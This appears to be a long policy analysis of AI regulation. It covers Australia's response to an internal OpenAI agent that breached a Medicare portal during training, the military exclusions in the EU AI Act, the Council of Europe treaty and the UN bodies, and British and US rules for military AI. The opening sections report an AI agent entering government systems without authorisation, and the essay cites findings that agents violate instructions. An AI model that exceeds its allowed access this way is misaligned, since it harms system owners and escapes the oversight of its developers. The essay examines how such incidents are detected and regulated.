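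The government heard nothing for almost three months. OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. In November, at a senator's request, the government tabled emails and texts in parliament that explain the delay.

| Delay | Length | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally, by August 12 | up to 54 days | closer monitoring of agents during training |
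| From that record to OpenAI's email on September 10 | at least 29 days | a legal deadline for reports |
| From the email's arrival until Services Australia's staff dealt with it | about 36 hours | a staffed contact point for AI companies |
| From the email's arrival until the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | nine days | better links between agencies |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Under a hypothetical deadline of three days from discovery, the email would have come about 26 days earlier, but the government would still have learned of the breach eight weeks late. A reporting rule therefore does little unless companies must also monitor their agents before release.

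OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had entered more than one Australian government website without authorisation. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

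### The government's inquiry

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach in New York on September 23. The next day his department, PM&C, published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The document listed Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the national cyber security coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate as participants, but not the Defence Department. The directorate, like America's NSA, both gathers foreign intelligence and defends government networks.

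PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had told the government too late and in the wrong way. It also found that the government's procedures, which officials had designed and tested for malicious attacks, worked poorly for an unintended intrusion. Officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they were unsure whether it was a new kind of incident.

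The review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all. One was to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a set time, including "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that a model's developers did not intend. Another was to look at reforming the criminal law, possibly with penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop one's own model from doing harm. It is still unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

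The review also suggested closer relations with the companies, including exchanging staff with frontier developers and encouraging them to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them. This is sensible, because a law that covers only companies wanting to do business in the country gives the government little leverage over a developer that doesn't. The June agent was internal, and it could have reached the portal even if OpenAI had never sold anything in Australia. But officials who hope that a company will open a laboratory may hesitate to fine it. This is a mild form of the conflict that troubled the American Atomic Energy Commission, and it doesn't arise from defence work.

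The inquiry was a civilian one into a leak of health statistics, but the government at first released only the recommendations. Albanese suggested that it withheld the report for national security reasons. PM&C has since published the report.

### What the regulator would do

Albanese announced the regulator on November 10. It would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). White reported that companies would have to manage serious risks, admit outside evaluators, keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, and quickly report incidents, including misaligned behaviour.

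The duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment may be the most useful. The June agent was not a product, so a law that applied only from a model's release would not have covered it.

Officials gave the job of testing to the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, rather than to the planned regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, said it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The institute also advises existing regulators on whether AI companies comply with the law, including standards of fairness and transparency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. In this respect, its remit is wider than that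 of Britain's institute, which gave up work on bias.

The institute is very new. As of July 2026, it had only recently gained a general manager, and its first publication was a study of AI agents that the department had commissioned from the Gradient Institute. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered that study on August 12. By then, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach, but the institute only heard about it five weeks later.

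The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Giving all the testing to one institute means two teams won't compete for these people, but it also leaves the regulator dependent on a department that promotes industry. The US Congress faced a similar choice in 1974 and insisted that the new nuclear regulator have its own research staff. Australia could keep its present plan and still protect the regulator by giving it the right to order tests and see the full results.

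The government has also not set out the penalties. According to ABC News, its documents count only the most advanced models of the day as frontier AI. That clearly includes OpenAI's models but may not include those of a company whose best model is six months behind. The law will need to specify how many hours "rapid" means. Many of these choices will go through a new Office of AI in PM&C, which coordinates the design of the standards and brings together AI work from across government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

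### Defence, intelligence and space

Neither the duties announced so far nor the review's terms of reference mention AI used by the armed forces or on satellites. As in the British proposals, the duties would apply to developers, whoever their customers were. The Defence Department and the intelligence agencies would have no duties as users, nor would a satellite operator that bought its AI from somebody else.

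Australia's existing rules do not fill the gap. The country has no general AI law, and its 2019 AI Ethics Principles are voluntary, as the Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment* explains. The Digital Transformation Agency's 2024 policy on the public service's use of AI exempted the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, though they could choose to adopt parts of it. A military exclusion in the new law would follow that precedent.

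The government's AI safety priorities are also mainly civilian, although it calls AI a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security. Fraser (2026) lists the safety priorities that a group of ministers published in July, which include privacy, safety at work, prices set by surveillance of customers, and a legal duty of care for digital services. Another, a framework for automated decisions by government, might cover some military administration. None is about weapons or military operations, and the armed forces are left to work out for themselves how to assure the AI they use.

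### Speed, and what produced it

Albanese announced the regulator seven weeks after he disclosed the breach. The government had been slower to respond to a wider proposal, and less receptive. In November 2024, a Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) called for a law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, explicitly including general-purpose models. The government did not reply until April 2026, when it said existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

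The comparison makes the narrow remit look somewhat better than it is. Albanese had already promised national AI standards in July, in *AI in Australia's interests*, before the government knew about the breach, so the regulator was an addition to work in progress. The embarrassment of September might also have sped up a broader bill. Still, writing duties for a handful of frontier developers is much easier than deciding which uses of AI in banks, schools and clinics count as high-risk, a decision that would have involved most of the government.

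Some people would object that even this remit is too wide. Their case is probably best stated in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), which in April preferred to review and adapt existing laws. Existing regulators know their own fields, and a new authority may duplicate their work or discourage investment. The concern about investment matters to the federal government. The terms of reference for the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) record that productivity growth in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years.

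The Medicare breach weakens this objection but does not defeat it. Existing arrangements allowed a foreign company to withhold the news for a month and then send it to a public inbox. That is a strong argument for compulsory reporting, but the government could have added this requirement to its cyber security laws and let an existing agency enforce it. The case for a separate regulator rests more on its other duties. Somebody has to judge whether a developer's controls during training are good enough, and no privacy or consumer regulator was set up to do that.

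Starting from an incident also affects what a regulator is likely to notice. The June breach had a date, a victim and a server log, all of which would be missing if an AI tool gave slightly worse advice to some patients over several years. The tool's maker may also be far too small to count as a frontier developer. The review itself observed that AI would change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard besides cyberattacks. If the regulator's first staff all come from cyber security, it may be slow to address those other hazards.

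### The same agent in a military network

The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, argued in 2025 that Australia needed a safety institute because malicious use and loss of control are national security problems. The Medicare breach supports the argument about loss of control, since an AI agent entered a government system with no enemy directing it. It gives less support to putting security agencies in charge, because the longest delays happened inside OpenAI, where no Australian agency could see them, and the procedures that then worked poorly were designed for hostile attacks.

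Those agencies do have information that a civilian regulator needs. In October the Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat as foreign governments used it for hacking. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). A regulator that receives a report of a strange intrusion will often need the directorate's help to work out whether it came from a rogue AI agent or a Chinese or Russian one.

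If the June agent had broken into a Defence Department network instead, the planned rules would still require OpenAI to report the breach to the regulator, because the duty to report would not depend on who the victim was. But Defence would probably classify the details, and investigators without clearance would have to rely on the department's account of what had happened.

The problem would be worse if the army ran the model itself. If soldiers used it on a closed network to plan supplies and it broke into a personnel database without being told to, OpenAI could not report the incident because it would not see the logs. The Defence Department could, but nothing in the announced plan would require it to. Meanwhile, hospitals might be using a version with the same fault, and the regulator would be supervising that version without the best available evidence about it. A narrow remit could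 therefore leave civilians less safe, as well as soldiers.

Parliament could solve this without giving the regulator authority over the army, by requiring Defence to report faults in any model that civilians also use, with the operational details removed. The Signals Directorate would be well placed to pass on these reports, since it belongs to the defence portfolio and has already worked with the AI Safety Institute on the review. The reports would also need a deadline. The warning about Medicare took nine days to reach the institute from another civilian agency, even though nothing in it was classified, and a warning from the army would first have to pass a security review.

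## Laws and treaties that leave out the military: the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

Australia's government has not said whether its planned law will apply to the armed forces. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI all explicitly leave out military uses, on the assumption that some other law or forum will deal with them. The UN holds separate talks on military AI, but in November 2026 the longest-running of them again failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

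### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that companies sell them, or anybody uses them, "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes (*Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text).

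The EU AI Act excludes only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells a system to both an army and a fire service can't claim the exclusion for the whole product. The exclusion applies "where and in so far" as a system is used for those purposes, which means that lawyers have to look at each sale and each use separately. The same software can therefore be covered by the Act for one customer and excluded for another. Other phrases widen the exclusion. It covers systems used "with or without modification", so it can apply to an ordinary commercial product that an army uses unchanged. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is exempt in the same way as the service itself.

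The Act's explanation of the clause is worded slightly more loosely. The opening sentence of Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* describes the same exclusion without the word "exclusively". A recital helps courts to interpret a law but can't override an article, so the article's stricter wording should prevail. The rest of the recital deals with systems that change purpose.

### One drone under several sets of rules

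Suppose a company makes software that lets a drone's camera pick out people and vehicles, and at first sells it only to an army. The table shows how the Act would treat the software as it changes hands.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells only to the army | no | nobody |
| The police borrow an army drone to watch a demonstration | yes, even for a day | the police |
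| The company starts selling to police forces as well | yes | the company for the product, the police for how they use it |
| The army buys the police version and flies it in combat | not to the army's use | the company, because of its police sales |
| An intelligence service uses the drone only to follow foreign spies | no | nobody |

The police who borrow the drone are in the most awkward position. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, whoever moves a military system to civilian or police work has to make sure that it complies with the Act, unless it already does. But the company wrote the drone's documentation for the army, which may have classified it, and the police may have no right to see how the company trained the software. A careful police force would probably decide that it couldn't use the drone, but others might use it without checking whether it complies.

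The duties of the police and the company depend on what the software does. Software that recognises faces at a distance counts as high-risk, so the company would have to manage the risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack. If the software only counts people or spots lorries, it probably isn't high-risk, and few duties would apply. A military system that falls under the Act may therefore still never undergo a serious safety test. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this kind of system.

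### A model with both hospitals and armies as customers

Article 2(3) applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools. The Act has separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into such tools. Since August 2025 these developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by attacking them. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

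A developer keeps these duties when an army becomes a customer. Suppose a hospital, an army and a satellite operator all use the model that follows instructions hidden in documents. The developer would have to look for serious faults like this because it sells the model on the civilian market, and the army would benefit if it received the same fix. The defence ministry's own rules, rather than the Act, would cover how the army connects the model to its list of targets. The satellite operator might also come under a space law that the Commission has proposed.

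That limits how much an army can rely on the Act. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body that also leaves out the military, concluded that testers must evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. A model that is safe enough for summarising patients' records may be unsafe in a targeting room where officers have thirty seconds to check each suggestion.

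The wording is less clear about a model that a company trains for one army and sells to nobody else, because the exclusion mentions "systems" and not "models". A court would probably treat the model as excluded too, since the same reasons apply, but lawyers could dispute this.

### Why the clause exists

The legal reason is that the EU can act only where its treaties allow, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. Recital 24 adds that defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for military uses. The strength of that argument depends on how well international law regulates military AI.

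The treaty does not clearly support a clause as wide as Article 2(3). In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice considered orders that made telecoms companies keep or hand over customers' data for security purposes, in cases brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because national security was their responsibility. The court disagreed, because the orders placed duties on private companies. Article 2(3) exempts private companies from the Act whenever they work exclusively on national security, which, according to Verfassungsblog, contravenes the earlier case law. A future ruling could therefore narrow the clause without new legislation.

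The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments pressed to add national security, and negotiators settled the present clause in the final stages of the talks, according to Verfassungsblog. Intelligence services had an interest in the wider exclusion because they don't want to explain their tools to a civilian regulator. The governments also had to approve the Act, so the exclusion was probably one of the concessions needed to pass it.

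### How large is the loophole?

The rights groups warned in 2023 that risky systems could be relabelled as security tools. That risk depends on the line between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which is part of ordinary police work and which the Act covers. The Court of Justice has described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, for instance against terrorism, and has ranked it above the fight against ordinary serious crime. But the police also investigate terrorism, so if officers use the drone to follow a suspected bomber, they could plausibly describe the operation either way.

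The Act does not require anyone to approve or register a claim that a use is for national security. A regulator or a judge could reject the claim, but would first have to find out that the system existed. According to Verfassungsblog, it is hard in practice to tell which uses are for national security, and the clause is likely to create legal uncertainty. Verfassungsblog also suggests that other laws might limit the clause's effect. For example, governments still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights when they watch a demonstration, even if they call the operation national security.

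Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, fears that security agencies' use of AI will give discriminatory policing a "veneer of technical objectivity", and doubts that removing bias from the software would help much. Much of this concerns police and immigration authorities, which the Act covers but gives special treatment under other clauses, so changing Article 2(3) would not deal with it.

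The loophole is smaller than the 2023 warning implied for products on the open market, because any police or civilian sales bring a product back under the Act. It is much larger for the tools outsiders are least likely to hear about, those that a security service builds for itself or orders from a contractor.

The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025, which would postpone the high-risk duties, did not propose to change Article 2(3). The package would make the Act easier to comply with in several ways, but it would not extend the Act to armies or exempt more police work. The clause seems more likely to change through a court case.

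### The Council of Europe's treaty and South Korea's law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States and Israel, though signing alone does not bind a country to carry out the treaty.

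The convention treats defence and national security differently. Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty altogether. The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already keeps defence out of its work. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required" to apply the convention when protecting its national security interests, but it can choose to apply it to its intelligence services. If it doesn't, those services are still supposed to comply with international law, including human rights law, and to respect democratic institutions.

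That condition is an improvement on the EU's clause, which has none. But it mostly repeats obligations that countries already have, and the convention has no court or fines to enforce it. The EU's clause is more useful for dual-use products, because a company knows that its duties apply again once it has even one civilian customer. The convention binds governments and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

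South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also excludes AI that is solely for national defence or security, and leaves the government to specify by decree which systems those are.

### The UN's civilian panel and dialogue

The UN discusses civilian and military AI in separate meetings with different participants. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and campaigners for up to two days.

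The military exclusion became firmer as diplomats redrafted the text. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The June 24 draft stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" AI for military purposes, which might have let the scientists argue that their own reports could still mention the subject. The July 17 draft removed that argument by applying the exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" as well. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept that wording.

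The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI kept to this limit. Its first report, in July 2026, covers subjects from farming to the loss of control over AI agents, but leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. The panel also concluded that it could not assess the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technology. It could discuss whether AI helps a terrorist make a virus, but not whether it helps a government's weapons laboratory do so, even if both used the same model. It found that AI is lowering the expertise a terrorist would need, though the size of the danger remains poorly understood.

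Some of the civilian findings also apply to military AI. The panel reported, for instance, that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions and that some already violate them. An agent planning an army's supplies is not protected against this. But a defence ministry that wants to ignore this finding can point out that the panel wasn't writing about defence.

The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its four themes, according to the United Nations (2026), were the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report is due in time for it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel also plans short briefs, possibly including one on AI in space, which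 would be hard to write without discussing satellites that serve both armies and civilians.

### The separate talks on military AI

At the UN, military AI falls to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution from this committee, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), which affirms that international law, including human rights law and the laws of war, applies throughout the life of a military AI system. Such resolutions make recommendations to governments but do not bind them. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN secretary-general followed the resolution in 2025 with a first report on military AI, and that the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. They judged that many of the conversations were still at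 an "exploratory stage".

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, take place outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. The third, planned for September 2025, took place in Spain in February 2026. There, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the summits and a voluntary declaration that the United States launched in 2023 with moving the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, although neither includes every country.

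The oldest talks are about autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty with 128 member states. Its members have agreed a binding ban before, in 1995, on lasers designed to blind people. A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

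Bruun and colleagues report growing support for a two-tier treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. Experts have not agreed which weapons belong in which tier, and in 2025 they still disagreed about which weapons to discuss.

- **Lethal weapons.** China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most other countries wanted to drop it, because a weapon that injures people or destroys buildings might then escape the rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested a compromise, which was to keep the word but state that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded.
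- **Identifying targets.** India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. They feared that a looser one would take in guided missiles. Most others thought that "identify" would narrow the talks too much, since selecting a target already involves identifying it.
- **Human control.** Most countries accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the laws of war already require such control. The United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to obey the law, but not as a legal requirement.

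These definitions matter for the same reason that the word "exclusively" matters in the EU's Act. A government can keep a weapon out of a future treaty by narrowing the definition, without having to defend the weapon.

### What happened in November 2026

In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to move towards negotiations. The convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026, when the experts' three-year term ended. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention's consensus rule lets a few objectors block a decision, and the conference closed on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous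 weapons* (2026).

The members did give the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The members will decide after the drafting whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

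Both reactions are fair. Drafting an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements of one, and a finished text would make it harder for governments to use disagreements over wording as an excuse. But the states that objected in 2026 will have the same power to object in 2028. The number of supporters is also a little less certain than it looks. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots titled its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

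The majority could negotiate outside the Geneva talks. The General Assembly does not need consensus, and in May 2025 it hosted two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with 96 countries taking part. Many delegates valued discussing subjects that get little attention in Geneva, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. Supporters could also write a treaty outside the UN, as other countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Bruun and colleagues found that most countries still preferred Geneva in 2025. One likely reason is that the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and if they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the countries best able to build such weapons.

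### Did leaving out the military make agreement easier?

Leaving out the military probably made agreement easier at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel and the dialogue without a vote, and Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Eight months earlier, Russia and North Korea had voted against the resolution on military AI, so a single resolution covering both subjects would very likely have lost that consensus. The panel's members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, who reached broad agreement on a report about some of the most contested questions in AI. Their governments seem very unlikely to let the UN recruit them to assess each other's weapons.

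Still, the Assembly could have created a panel with a wider remit by majority vote, which is how it adopted the military resolution. The civilian text was also easy to accept because governments only have to attend a meeting and read a report, whereas a weapons treaty would require them to give something up. The contrast between the two sets of talks therefore doesn't prove that governments accepted the civilian text because it left out the military.

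Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes other disputes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, though four of its members work mainly for American ones. The governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. Leaving out the military therefore removed only one likely source of conflict. It also did not keep the support of the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

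The EU's treaties and the Council of Europe's statute left little choice but to exclude armies. The EU chose to exclude national security as well, which gave governments a broader exemption than the Court of Justice's earlier rulings suggested they were entitled to.

### Has the military track produced binding rules?

Countries have not agreed on any binding rules written for military AI. Their talks have mainly produced a recommendation from the General Assembly, declarations that countries may sign or ignore, and two more years of drafting. The existing laws of war do forbid attacks on civilians, and an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Defence ministries usually do this check themselves, in secret, and it tests whether a weapon is lawful, so an unreliable weapon could still pass.

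This weakens the EU's argument that international law is the better place to regulate military AI. The argument would be strong if governments had used the separate track to write suitable rules, but so far they have mainly used it to discuss whether such rules are necessary.

Some military AI is also left out of both tracks. The Geneva experts discuss weapons like the Russian drone that killed Ukrainian civilians in July, but not tools like the algorithm reportedly behind the American strike on a school, because people were supposed to check the algorithm's choice before anybody fired. The AI Act would not cover a European army's version of that tool either. The REAIM summits and the General Assembly's informal exchanges cover such tools, but neither can require an army to test one.

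## Safety regulators inside defence: British military aviation and today's rules for military AI

No treaty or European law requires armies to test their AI, so defence ministries mostly check it themselves. A ministry can still separate the people who check equipment from those who buy and use it, as Britain did for military aircraft in 2010 after a fire that killed 14 people. Neither Britain nor the United States has gone as far for military AI, and in 2025 the Pentagon halved the staff of the office that came closest.

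### The Nimrod fire

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Some of the fuel probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft caught fire, and all 14 people on board died.

The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concentrated on the aircraft's safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

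The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk from the hot pipe and the refuelling equipment, and so prevented the loss. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Independent reported further findings that BAE had deliberately concealed the scale of the hazard from the ministry, and that the ministry had failed in its own duty to ensure the fleet was safe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* points out that the armed forces had used safety cases only since 2002, so inexperience may explain some of these failures.

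Haddon-Cave also blamed cost-cutting. In a later speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that a 1998 defence review led to funding cuts and major reorganisation between 2000 and 2005, when the safety case was being written. His report found that the cuts set off one reorganisation after another, and that managers came to care more about financial targets than about whether aircraft were fit to fly. The ministry's focus on safety was diluted even though it had not taken on any new task.

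The case suggests that expertise and access are not enough. The people who wrote the safety case knew the aircraft, could inspect it and had the necessary clearances. But the ministry had nobody outside the project who would read their work sceptically and could refuse to accept it.

### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations by his own count, many of them about who was responsible for what, and the government accepted almost all of them. The main result was the Military Aviation Authority, which opened in April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying, audits the units and companies that operate and maintain aircraft, and can withdraw its approval from them. It does not buy aircraft or command the squadrons that fly them. Senior officers known as duty holders are personally responsible for the risks to life in the flying they oversee. In 2015 the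 ministry combined the authority with its other safety regulators in a new Defence Safety Authority.

The aviation regulator is independent of the squadrons but not of the ministry, which funds it. Many of its staff are serving officers who may later want a job in a command they have audited. The American board that oversees nuclear weapons plants is outside the department responsible for them, but it can only advise. When there is pressure to fly an aircraft soon, the regulator's power to refuse is probably more useful than independence from the ministry would be.

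The military regulator's safety record is difficult to judge. In November 2011 an ejection seat fired while a Red Arrows display jet was on the ground, killing the pilot, Sean Cunningham. The Health and Safety Executive, a civilian regulator, prosecuted the seat's manufacturer, Martin-Baker, which pleaded guilty and was fined £1.1 million in 2018. Comparing the number of accidents before and after 2010 would not show much, because fatal accidents are rare and the air force now flies fewer aircraft. Knowing how often the military regulator has delayed something commanders wanted would be more revealing.

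The prosecution shows that a civilian regulator can act on a military death without running military safety. The regulator could prosecute the supplier but not the ministry, because the Crown is immune from prosecution under health and safety law.

### Britain's rules for military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, sets out Britain's main rules for military AI. It covers nearly all AI in defence, from software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures to language models for personnel work, but exempts search engines and low-risk office tools. A project team must define the conditions in which its system will work, set performance targets, test the system in and beyond those conditions, and monitor it in use. If the system turns out to pose unacceptable risks, the team must stop using it until somebody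 at the right level has reviewed it.

The more serious the ethical risk, the more senior the person who must approve the project. The command or agency that wants the system can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

Teams rate the risk that remains once their safeguards are in place "and working as intended". A team that overestimates its safeguards can therefore rate the risk too low and avoid senior scrutiny. The Nimrod's engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed the aircraft was safe before they had finished checking it. The directive singles out weapons and contentious uses for special attention from a central policy unit, but again the level of risk determines whether a project has to go to that unit.

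Each part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer and must submit a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 such organisations, including the Army, the maker of Britain's nuclear warheads and a steelworks in Sheffield. The officers make sure that their own organisation has procedures for testing and certifying systems, but do not test or certify systems themselves, so they are more like compliance managers than regulators. The list also includes the Defence Safety Authority, which has to appoint an officer like the others. An AI autopilot would presumably still come under the aviation regulator, but a targeting tool on a laptop has no equivalent regulator.

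The ministry is fairly frank about its limited progress. It described the JSP 936 directive as an "ideal end state" in 2024, and a year later said its work on responsible AI was at "a formative stage". The biggest difficulty, according to the statements, was a shortage of qualified people. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* found that contracts did not yet include specific terms for the duty to monitor AI in use. Monitoring matters because a model that did well in tests may fail months later, once conditions or the enemy's methods have changed.

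Outsiders can read the directive and a summary of the yearly statements. The summary ends by promising to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them. The ministry also has an ethics panel of academics, campaigners and people from industry, some of them critics, which had met ten times by October 2025. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), officials told members that they wanted advice on putting the directive into practice rather than comments on its text. The ministry's toolkit for rating ethical risk is not open to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI teams. Ministers give Parliament assurance based on what the organisations that use the AI tell them.

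*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for this secrecy, its reliance on contractors and its weak safeguards. Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of the conditions in which a system fails would be very useful to an enemy, but publishing a blank risk-assessment form seems unlikely to help one.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The American rules are narrower but more demanding at the top. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

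Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and before use in the field. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence must agree each time. Before development, they check seven points, including whether the design takes account of the risk to people who aren't targets and whether there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check another seven, and the tests must have taken place. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially.

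The table compares the two systems.

| | Britain: JSP 936 | United States: Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | almost all AI in defence | autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Who approves the riskiest systems | a top civil servant, or ministers | three senior Pentagon officials, twice |
| Who approves the rest | a central committee or the command itself | the ordinary procurement system |
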